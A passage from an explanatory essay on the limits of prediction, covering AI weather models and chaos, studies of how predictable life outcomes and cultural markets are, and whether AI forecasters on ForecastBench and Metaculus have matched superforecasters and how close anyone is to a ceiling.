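Researchers can now test the limit with AI weather models, which are neural networks that learn from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. These models now rival the best physics-based ones, but they have not produced useful forecasts beyond the usual horizon when they start from ordinary data. Garg and colleagues tested ten of them from 30 starting dates and found that the models' forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for about 7 to 10 days.

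Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested whether a better starting state would let a machine-learning model forecast further ahead. They ran Google DeepMind's GraphCast from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the actual weather and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, first fitting two days of weather and then extending the period three days at a time.

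At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average, and each of the 732 improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days of weather. These forecasts showed some skill at 33 days and were useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days. The changes to the starting states were no larger than typical errors in weather data, so the adjusted states could plausibly have been closer to the truth than the originals.

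The result is much less useful to a forecaster than it sounds, because Vonich and Hakim used the weather that followed to find the starting states. Nearly all of the 33 days fall within the 32 days they fitted. Forecasts fitted to only 14 days kept some advantage for about two more weeks, but this is not surprising, because anyone who knew the weather up to day 14 could start a new forecast then and beat one made on day 0.

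Chaos may even have helped with the fitting. Small differences in GraphCast double about once a day, so a tiny change to the starting state can have an enormous effect over 30 days. The fitting procedure can use such changes to push the forecast towards the right answer, including by compensating for faults in the model. A good match therefore does not prove that the starting state was correct, though there must be some real structure behind the result, since the starting state contains only 1.6% as many numbers as the month of weather it has to match.

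Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the same adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. If the adjustments only corrected errors in the data, they should have helped both models about equally. At four days, the adjustments reduced the error by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather, and they made some Pangu-Weather forecasts worse. The difference is partly due to Pangu-Weather being unable to use all the information in the adjusted states. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments correct both errors in the data and errors particular to GraphCast.

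There is also no obvious way to find such states in time. The adjustments were worked out from the weather that followed, which a forecaster doesn't yet have. Adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all the benefit came from changes specific to one day's weather. The changes also had to be so fine that ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, was too coarse for fitting much more than 14 days. No weather instrument approaches that accuracy. Vonich and Hakim say that finding the states in real time remains an open question.

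### Why less detail can give a better forecast

Vonich and Hakim suggest that their result is easiest to explain if small-scale errors only weakly affect large-scale weather. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had already found signs that errors in the large-scale data, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest scales, often limit storm forecasts. If so, large patterns could be predictable well beyond two weeks. But GraphCast is poor evidence about small-scale errors, because it doesn't represent the motions in which they grow.

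Other AI weather models have the same gap. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the difference between two starting states a thousand times smaller than usual. The difference grew very quickly in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's argument implies, but not in Pangu-Weather. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced this to training data that are too coarse to show small, fast motions. AI models trained on such data are still chaotic, but their errors grow at the same rate however small they are, without the faster growth at small scales that Lorenz described.

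Hassanzadeh and colleagues first showed this in a toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of identical design on data that varied in completeness. The network trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times. Errors grew about eight times more slowly in the network trained on less data.

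They then ran the four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the weather in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but for only 2.0 days with one-hour steps, where tiny errors grew much faster. Some of this loss probably arises because the one-hour version needs 24 times as many steps and can add a new error at each. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, likewise found that a small AI model did better when it jumped straight to the target date than when it took many short steps. But the number of steps doesn't explain all of the loss, since networks in the toy atmosphere that never saw the fast variables mostly kept their slow error growth even with very short steps.

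Leaving out detail could improve a forecast. A model that simulates every thunderstorm over the Atlantic will put many of them in the wrong place, where they heat the wrong air and soon distort the wider winds. A coarser model doesn't simulate individual thunderstorms. Instead, it applies the average heating that storms usually cause under such conditions, which it has learned from past weather. This average is never exactly right, but it may cause less error than simulating storms in the wrong places.

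The way the networks learn has a similar effect. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If a front might arrive at either of two places, the model predicts a blurred front across both. This improves the score but hides the sharp features that do the most damage, and AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes. A model whose errors grow too slowly may also produce forecasts that agree with one another too closely, which would make its probabilities overconfident.

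An accepted limit may therefore belong partly to the method used to measure it. A detailed simulation shows how long a forecast lasts when the forecaster has to simulate the details, but someone who needs only the large pattern may do better without them. Likewise, the 2.0 days that Pangu-Weather managed with one-hour steps is plainly not a limit set by the atmosphere. But real thunderstorms still push the winds away from the average, and a coarse model that omits them cannot foresee those pushes. If they matter as much as Lorenz thought, they will limit the coarse model's forecasts too, though nobody yet knows to how many days.

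A perfect reasoner with today's instruments could choose the best level of detail for each question and estimate the starting state of the atmosphere more accurately from the same observations. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving the starting error would extend forecasts by about two days. The gain could be larger if large-scale weather is less sensitive to small disturbances than their models imply. To show that, someone would have to issue the longer forecasts before the weather happened.

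## How much of social life stays unpredictable with good data?

Meteorologists can estimate how far ahead the weather is predictable because they have equations for the motion of air. Nobody has comparable equations for families, hit songs or revolutions. Researchers can measure how well the best available methods predict such things, but poor predictions may be due to chance or missing information.

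### 160 teams and 4,242 families

The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to predict six outcomes for these families when the child was 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the main carer had taken job training. Entrants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, which researchers had gathered from interviews, tests and home visits by the time the child was nine. Entrants also received the six outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for the other half.

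The organizers scored the entries by R², the share of the baseline's squared error that a forecast removes:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast) / (mean squared error of the baseline)

The baseline was the average outcome among the families used for training. A forecast scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it only matches the baseline. For a yes-or-no outcome, the mean squared error is the Brier score.

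Many of the 160 teams used machine learning. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression on four variables did almost as well and beat many of the entries. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and her marital status at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine.

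For each outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The teams also tended to make errors about the same families, so a different method probably wouldn't have helped much. But they all had the same data, which may have lacked crucial facts. In a brief from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2020), the sociologist Sara McLanahan said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. She thought it was too early to know which.

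### Where the errors came from

To find out, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far better or worse than the best entry had predicted. They also split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

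E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is the child's grade average, X is everything recorded about the child, and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right, which Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error, is how much grade averages vary among children with identical records. The second, learning error, is how far the prediction is from the true average for such children.

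Their irreducible error is irreducible only for a given set of variables. It therefore includes errors that better records could remove, as well as truly irreducible uncertainty. The interviews turned up examples of both, on a grade scale from 1 to 4:

| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the records lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent that term attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games |
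| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | An elderly neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents helped in many ways |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought physically, but the survey's worst option was "not very close" |

No survey at age nine could have recorded Charles's term in the basement, because it came years later. A longer survey might have recorded Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's fights. But Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall.

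The interviews can't measure how much of the error each cause explains. People readily find reasons for a surprising result once they know it, and many children go through similar troubles without failing at school. The researchers reduced one source of bias by not telling the main interviewer the child's grades or the model's prediction.

Learning error is large because there is so much to learn from so few families. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. If an expert kept only 1,000 variables and considered them singly and in pairs, there would still be 500,500 quantities to estimate from 2,121 families. Even a perfect reasoner that made the best use of those families and everything else it knew about children could not derive half a million reliable numbers from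 them.

Data from more families would reduce learning error without affecting the first term. Asking more questions would reduce the first term but could increase learning error, since ordinary methods may mistake coincidences for patterns. A perfect reasoner would give useless answers no weight, so extra questions could not make its predictions worse on average.

### Why a low score doesn't prove a limit

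The forecasters may have had the wrong variables. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* reports an R² of only 0.013 for predictions of individual lifespans, with most predictions falling between 76 and 82 years. But the models used basic social and demographic facts, and a doctor who had examined the same people would have known much more. Other data can be surprisingly informative. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* based its predictions on essays by British people born in 1958. Older methods would have struggled to use such essays at all.

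R² also depends on which outcome is being predicted. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out that 21% of the carers in the contest's training data had lost a job but only 6% of the families had been evicted, which makes the R² scores for the two outcomes hard to compare. For rare events, R² can be low even when the forecasts are very useful. Suppose half of all families have a 10% chance of eviction, the other half have a 2% chance, and nobody could know more than that. A forecaster who knew which half each family was in would have an R² of only 0.03. Yet a charity that could afford to help half the families could use the forecasts to reach the half with five-sixths of the evictions.

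Some targets are noisier than others. Charles did badly in the term the survey happened to ask about, but he told the interviewers he got As in later years. An average over several years would have been easier to predict. Similarly, Yan and Rahal note that it is easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when.

### Running history more than once

If researchers could run history twice from the same starting point, they could measure the role of chance without needing a good model. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the outcomes of two independent runs. For any forecast based only on what the runs have in common, the smallest possible mean squared error is

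½ E[(Y₁ − Y₂)²]

For example, suppose a song gets 10% of all downloads in half of the possible runs and 2% in the rest. The best forecast is 6%, which is always wrong by 4 percentage points, so its squared error is 16. Two runs agree half the time and differ by 8 points otherwise, so their average squared difference is 32, and half of that is again 16.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, came close to doing this with a website called Music Lab. Across two experiments, 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In each experiment, the site showed a fifth of the visitors only the names of the songs and bands. It divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their world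 had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

The same song did better in some worlds than in others. Some variation would have occurred because different people visited each world, so the researchers also split the visitors who had chosen independently into two random groups and compared the groups. The worlds differed more than these groups did. The songs that independent visitors liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

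In the first experiment, the site scattered the songs across a grid. In the second, it listed them in order of downloads, which made the counts harder to ignore. The most popular songs then took a larger share of downloads and became harder to predict. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, showed visitors download counts that reversed the songs' true order of popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

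According to Salganik and colleagues, knowing more about the songs or the participants would not have made it possible to predict the differences between worlds. This holds for facts about the songs and about the participants as a group, because those were the same in every world. Someone who knew who would enter each world, in what order, and how each person would react could in principle have predicted every download. But the site assigned people at random as they arrived, so no advisor could have had that information at the start.

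The experiment also partly answers Yan and Rahal's point that some unmeasured fact might always improve a forecast. The differences between parallel worlds limit how accurate a forecast can be when it is based on facts the worlds share, even if it uses all of them, including those nobody has measured. Comparing people who gave the same survey answers is a weaker test, since they may differ in ways the survey missed.

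Some historical events come close to a random experiment. In *Hit or Miss*, Jones and Olken (2009) compared successful and failed assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. Whether a bullet kills a leader or narrowly misses is largely luck, so the countries in the two groups should otherwise be similar. When an autocrat was killed, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the following year than when the attempt failed, and these moves tended to last.

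If an autocrat's death never prevents such a move, then luck decided whether one happened in about 13 of every 100 assassination attempts. Chance can therefore change a country's course, though in most cases the country would have gone the same way whether or not the leader died. An advisor could not have foreseen which attempts would succeed, but it could have said beforehand what was likely to follow in either case.

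### Simulating the role of chance

Before turning to simulations, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how often Twitter users would repost a link. They had a month of data, with 852 million posts by 51 million users, and tested their models on the last week. Information about the content gave an R² below 0.05, while basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding how often people had reposted the same user in the past raised the R² to 0.42, or to 0.48 for posts with complete data, and nothing else they added helped much.

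Martin and colleagues then built an artificial network of 7 million users, in which each person who shared a link passed it to each neighbour with a fixed probability. They simulated 8 billion cascades, including 1,000 for each combination of starting user and contagiousness, so that only luck varied within each set. When all links were equally contagious, a forecaster who knew the network's settings perfectly would have had an R² of about 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15% around its average, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, even for a forecaster who knew how contagious each link was. They think this is because the more contagious links produce larger cascades, whose sizes vary more.

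Errors in the forecaster's knowledge lowered R² further. In one set of simulations, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error in the estimate of contagiousness rose from 20% to 30%.

The real score of 0.48 could therefore be fairly close to the ceiling, but the simulation can't show that it is. The program uses a random number wherever a real person would decide whether to repost, and someone who knew that person well might have predicted the decision. Forecasts improve greatly once a cascade has begun, because links that are popular early tend to stay popular. An advisor that can't pick next month's hit may still recognize it soon after it starts to spread.

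### Newer models and whole populations

More recent studies have used larger datasets and newer methods, with limited success. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) returned to the Fragile Families data and trained up to 15,160 models to predict each of 484 outcomes at age 15. The median R² was 0.03, only 0.01 better than a regression on a single variable.

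A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as the child's height (R² of 0.62) and household income (0.53). But a regression on the child's sex and height at age nine predicted height at 15 about as well as the best complicated model. Scales that combined several survey answers also had a higher median R² than other outcomes (0.06 against 0.02), presumably because some of the noise averaged out. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods, and have not yet tested newer ones such as models pretrained on many kinds of data tables.

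Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, ran a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government registers covering all of the roughly 6 million people in that age group. Others used a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people, which also asked whether they intended to have children. The organizers scored the entries by

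F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of predicted parents who did have a child, and R is the share of actual new parents whom the forecast identified. A perfect F1 is 1.

| Forecast | F1 with registers | F1 with survey |
|---|---|---|
| A few demographic facts | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Stated intention to have children | not available | 0.64 |
| Language model, and a model trained on life events | 0.57 | not tried |
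| Best entry | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because births were more common in the survey sample. But when Sivak and colleagues tested the best model from each source on the same people, the register model had the larger squared error. Training it on more people would not have helped much, since it improved only marginally after about 100,000 training cases. The best entries in both parts of the contest were ensembles of decision trees, an established method.

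To estimate the ceiling, Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and chance. Couples who wanted a child might conceive in the first month or not for years, some pregnancies ended in loss, and contraception sometimes failed. The lower ceilings assume that contraceptive failure causes 17% of births, and the higher ones assume 1%. The true ceiling could be higher, because medical tests might predict some of the fertility differences that the simulation treats as chance, or lower, because the simulation leaves out breakups, lost jobs and changes of mind.

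The best entries scored well below even the lower ceilings, so there is probably room to improve. Language models have become far more capable since the contest in 2024, and the models in the contest received only part of the available information. *The Book of Life approach* (2025), which describes how one team turned register records into written biographies for a language model, explains that limited computing power kept the biographies short and that the team was far from using all the data.

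These studies have not shown that newer models can raise the ceiling on accuracy, but they do show that asking the right question can improve predictions more than using a much larger dataset. When Sivak and colleagues removed the questions about intentions, the survey models did much worse, and no other variables made up for the loss. Adding the register model's predictions to the best survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available, so the registers also contained useful information that the survey lacked. An advisor with records of the whole population would still need to ask couples about their intentions to predict which of them would have a child.

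## How close are the best forecasters to the ceiling?

The contests on school grades and births gave every entrant the same records of the same people. Forecasters of elections, wars and interest rates find their own evidence, and researchers have scored them for decades. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' testable predictions about politics and economics. The experts did barely better than random guessing, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*. Tetlock later described a small group who did much better, whom he called superforecasters. By late 2026, the best AI systems had roughly caught up with them. It is much harder to say whether any person or machine could do far better.

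### Parity on ForecastBench

Tetlock is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing test of AI forecasters called ForecastBench. Each round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from regularly updated records, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The market questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and are more often about one-off events.

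Epoch AI notes that nobody knows the answers when the systems make their forecasts, so the systems cannot have learned them in training. Some earlier claims that AI had beaten superforecasters relied on events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an analysis from Metaculus, questions those claims because information about the outcomes can leak into the test.

ForecastBench converts a Brier score B into an index:

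100 × (1 − √B)

On this index, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and always right scores 100. In October 2026, Harford reported that superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best specialized AI system scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose language models with no special tuning scored just over 61. An index of 69 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.1.

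In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of every model. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a much closer result. If the top system, built by the company Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

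The institute claims only that parity is likely, and a test that finds no difference does not prove there is none. Its larger caveat is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so they and the AI systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

### Fresh human competition

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this frozen baseline. According to its *Not So Fast*, the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. *Not So Fast* also objects that many market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are unlike the problems decision-makers bring to the company. One superforecaster quoted in the company's *What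 Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually win by chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had announced no results by the start of December. Metaculus has more recent human scores. In its FutureEval tournaments, ten professional forecasters and many bots answer the same questions at the same time, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then combines the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. A score of zero means the teams tied, and a negative score means the professionals won.

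| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap between professionals and bots was far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. In July, Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus as evidence that humans remained ahead, but that lead has now almost disappeared.

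These results address the complaint about the frozen baseline better than any statistical adjustment could. But they cover a narrower skill than forecasting in general. All the spring questions resolved within about five months, and the professionals answered only 99 of them.

### Who beats the market price?

On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens amounts to a forecast of about 36%. An entrant could therefore score well by copying the market price.

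In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested how much 527 human and AI forecasters had added to the market's forecast. After correction for multiple tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Each would have done significantly better than the market if tested alone, and Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because others had singled them out beforehand. On the 57 market questions resolved so far, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100.

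The test compared each forecast with the price on the day forecasts were due, which reflected ten more days of news than the price forecasters were shown. Dominus summarizes the result as showing that no forecaster demonstrably beat the price it was shown, which would have been an easier test. Copying the older price would have scored about 70.9 on the market questions, and 69 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored higher. Some were probably lucky, and others may have looked up the newer price.

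Even so, much of AI systems' skill on these questions seems to come from market prices. Without the market price, the institute's basic models scored 51.5, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. With it they scored 68.1, which is still worse than copying the price unchanged. Good Judgment points to a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers.

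Superforecasters also had the price, and some mentioned it in their reasoning. Humans and machines that start from the same price will tend to get similar scores whether or not a much better forecast is possible.

### The case that little room is left

Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. Their football model used only home advantage and each team's win-loss record. Their film model predicted box-office takings from screen counts and online search traffic. The markets' root-mean-squared error was only about 3% lower than the model's for football and 6% lower for films, according to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an August 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. In terms of squared error, which the Brier score and R² use, the markets' error was about 6% and 12% lower. Reeves has since argued that most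 of the remaining error may be irreducible.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar claim about world events. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams with simple automated tools. They think that chance plays a large part in such events and that people are already near the limit. So far, AI has caught up with the best humans without clearly passing them, which fits this prediction but would also fit if AI were about to pass them.

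Alexander replies that sport is a poor guide because its organizers work to keep it unpredictable. Salary caps and draft systems even out the teams, since few people would watch a game with an obvious winner. When teams are so evenly matched, a small reduction in error can represent a lot of skill. In the football data, adding the teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home cut the error by 0.8 points, and switching to the market cut it by another 0.4, half as much as the records had.

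Goel, Reeves and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They looked separately at games between a team that usually won and one that usually lost, where the outcome should be easier to predict. Their simple model's error on these games was 13.5 points, against 13.0 and 13.2 for the two betting markets, so the markets' advantage was still small.

Alexander is still unconvinced, because people seem to forecast world events much better than they forecast sport. On the Brier score, Metaculus's professionals beat a forecaster who always says 50% by 0.13, while the sports markets beat one by only 0.04. This difference shows that the football figures can't be applied directly to geopolitics, but it doesn't show that there is more room for improvement. Many geopolitical questions have nearly certain answers, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. A test with many of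 those would give any sensible person a large lead over someone who always says 50%, even if nobody could improve on the professionals.

### Three guesses at the best possible score

Alexander then estimates how good the best possible AI could be, using a Metaculus scale on which professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight would score about 100. He calls each estimate an anchor, and each assumes that the best AI's lead over the best humans would be as large as the gain from some other advance.

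| Assumed size of the gain | Best possible score | Average forecast for events that do happen, if the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The markets' lead over simple models in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| The lead of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% |
| The lead of the best chess programs over the best human players | 85 | 62% |

Moving from 50% to 54% sounds trivial, but the average conceals larger movements. The AI doesn't know which events will happen, so it has to raise its forecast for some and lower it for others. Let q be its probability for an event that the market puts at 50%. If the market and the AI are both calibrated, q averages 0.5, and the average q among the events that do happen is

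E[q²] / E[q] = 0.5 + 2 Var(q)

An average of 54% therefore requires forecasts with a variance of 0.02. The AI could achieve this by forecasting 64% for half of the events and 36% for the other half. An average of 62% requires a variance of 0.06, or forecasts of roughly 75% and 25%. The Brier score would fall from 0.25 to 0.23 with the first set of forecasts and to 0.19 with the second. Both sets would help someone who should act if the chance is above 60%, but not someone who should act if it is above 10%.

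The anchors are weak evidence about where the ceiling is. The second anchor depends heavily on Samotsvety's score, which Alexander puts at 50 based on the team's own published record. One of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic. Samotsvety's lead over the professionals would then be 5 points instead of 15, and the estimate of the best possible score would fall from 65 to 45, below the 50 that Samotsvety's record suggests it already achieves. The chess anchor triples the same lead, so its estimate would fall from 85 to about 55.

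Chess also lacks the luck that the anchors are supposed to measure. Both players can see the whole board and there are no dice, so any shortfall from perfect play is a failure of reasoning. Today's programs can beat top players even after starting more than two pawns down, which shows that human reasoning about chess is far from perfect. Human reasoning about elections may be just as flawed, but even a forecaster who reasoned perfectly could not predict whatever part of the result was luck.

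The first anchor has a different problem, since nothing connects the markets' lead in 2010 with the lead that a perfect reasoner would have. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%. He calls the conversions between scales napkin maths, and concludes only that if AI brings gains like those of past advances, it would move such markets by 4 to 12 percentage points. The anchors show that gains of that size would be useful, but none of them uses evidence about how much of the uncertainty in world events is irreducible, so they cannot rule out a ceiling just above today's scores or one far higher.

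### Why a tie doesn't reveal the ceiling

A forecasting contest measures a forecaster's total score, not how much of it better reasoning could remove. Suppose humans and AI tie with Brier scores of 0.1. If every event really had a chance of either 11% or 89%, and both stated those chances correctly, a perfect reasoner with the same information would score 0.1 too. But the same tie could occur if thinking harder about the same evidence would have revealed every outcome, in which case better reasoning could have removed the whole 0.1.

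Some evidence suggests that individual forecasters are below the ceiling. Good Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals. Working together could not have helped if the individuals had been making the best possible use of all the available information. The same seems to hold for AI. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, though the difference could be noise.

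AI systems also make mistakes that look fixable. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that they sometimes cannot open web pages that people can read, misapply probability, or trust their own reasoning too much. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but others can check for these specific faults. Fixing them would raise scores by an unknown, perhaps small, amount.

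### What would a plateau look like?

If AI forecasters pulled far ahead of the best humans, that would show that the best humans were not near the limit. In July 2026, Alexander estimated that AI was gaining about 0.9 points a month on the Metaculus scale, a rate that would put it well past the best humans by mid-2027. He expects to have a good idea within a year of whether humans were near the limit, and a decisive answer within two years.

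A plateau would be harder to interpret. Scores might stop rising because the remaining uncertainty is irreducible or because every system reads the same public news. In the Dutch birth contest, training on more people hardly helped. Someone who saw only that result could have concluded that predictions had reached a ceiling, when the data lacked questions about whether people intended to have children.

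The case for a true ceiling would be stronger if scores stopped improving with more capable models, longer research and new kinds of evidence, such as private polls or interviews with officials. Systems built in different ways would also need to give nearly the same probabilities without copying one another or the market, and those probabilities would need to be calibrated. Even then, the ceiling would apply only to the questions and the range of evidence tested.

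Today's tests could easily miss a plateau or show a false one. The spring tournament's margin of error was about plus or minus 3.6 points, so the change from −1.3 to −0.3 in the summer is too small to show whether progress has slowed. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 13 times as many questions, or roughly 1,300. The professionals are also not a fixed baseline, because top forecasters already use AI in their research.

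ForecastBench's published index can also mislead because the institute rescales it according to how hard the current pool of questions is. Dominus found that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026 because the pool had become harder, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. An AI system could improve over such a period while its published score stayed flat. Giving old and new systems the same fresh questions on the same day would be a fairer way to look for a plateau.

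### Choosing what to ask

A forecaster near the ceiling on standard questions could still be much more useful if it answered questions that matter more to decisions. As the umbrella example showed, a forecast has no value unless it could change a decision. Most tournament questions come from a database or a betting site, so a system can top the leaderboard without helping anyone make a decision.

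Suppose a government can prepare for an epidemic at a cost of 1 unit, and an epidemic would cost 50 if the government were unprepared. It should prepare if the chance of an epidemic is above 2%. It believes the chance is 1%, so it does nothing and never asks for a forecast. An advisor then notices warning signs and raises the estimate to 20%. At that chance, preparing reduces the expected loss from 10 to 1, a saving of 9. Perfect foresight would save only another 0.8, by sparing the government the cost of preparing when no epidemic was coming. Nearly all the benefit comes from raising the question, since even a rough estimate would show that the chance is above 2%.

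Alexander says the coronavirus pandemic could have been so far from people's minds that nobody had written a question about it. He suggests that better forecasters might also be better at noticing such risks, but a tournament that supplies the questions cannot test this. Good Judgment also lists formulating the right questions among the skills that ForecastBench leaves out.

Decision-makers also need conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to unemployment with and without a tax cut. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind superforecasters on conditional questions in November 2026.

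Even a correct conditional forecast may not reveal what an action would cause. If a recession makes voters turn to the opposition, an opposition victory predicts a weak economy without causing it. To test whether AI can distinguish prediction from causation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times, much as the Music Lab experiment ran several histories from the same start. Real governments can't replay their decisions, so skill at the game would be only indirect evidence of skill at policy.

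High scores on ordinary questions may not carry over to unusual subjects either. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one. A single miss like this is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events that calibrated forecasters give a 5% chance should happen about one time in 20. But Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated errors in the same direction suggest that they could have done better with the evidence they had.

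The owner of an AI advisor can also ask it which questions matter. De Neufville expects AI's speed to help, because decision-makers need to explore many alternatives and understand what would make each outcome more or less likely. Convening human forecasters for every alternative is often too slow and expensive. An AI no more accurate than a superforecaster could examine hundreds of plans in an afternoon, including some its owner had not thought of.

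## How quickly does a forecasting advantage fade as the horizon lengthens?

The questions in the Metaculus tournaments where AI caught up with professional forecasters cover the next few months. An advisor's owner may care more about the next ten years. Nearly all forecasters get less accurate as they look further ahead, but that decline alone doesn't determine how long one forecaster's advantage lasts, because the gap between two forecasters can grow while both get worse.

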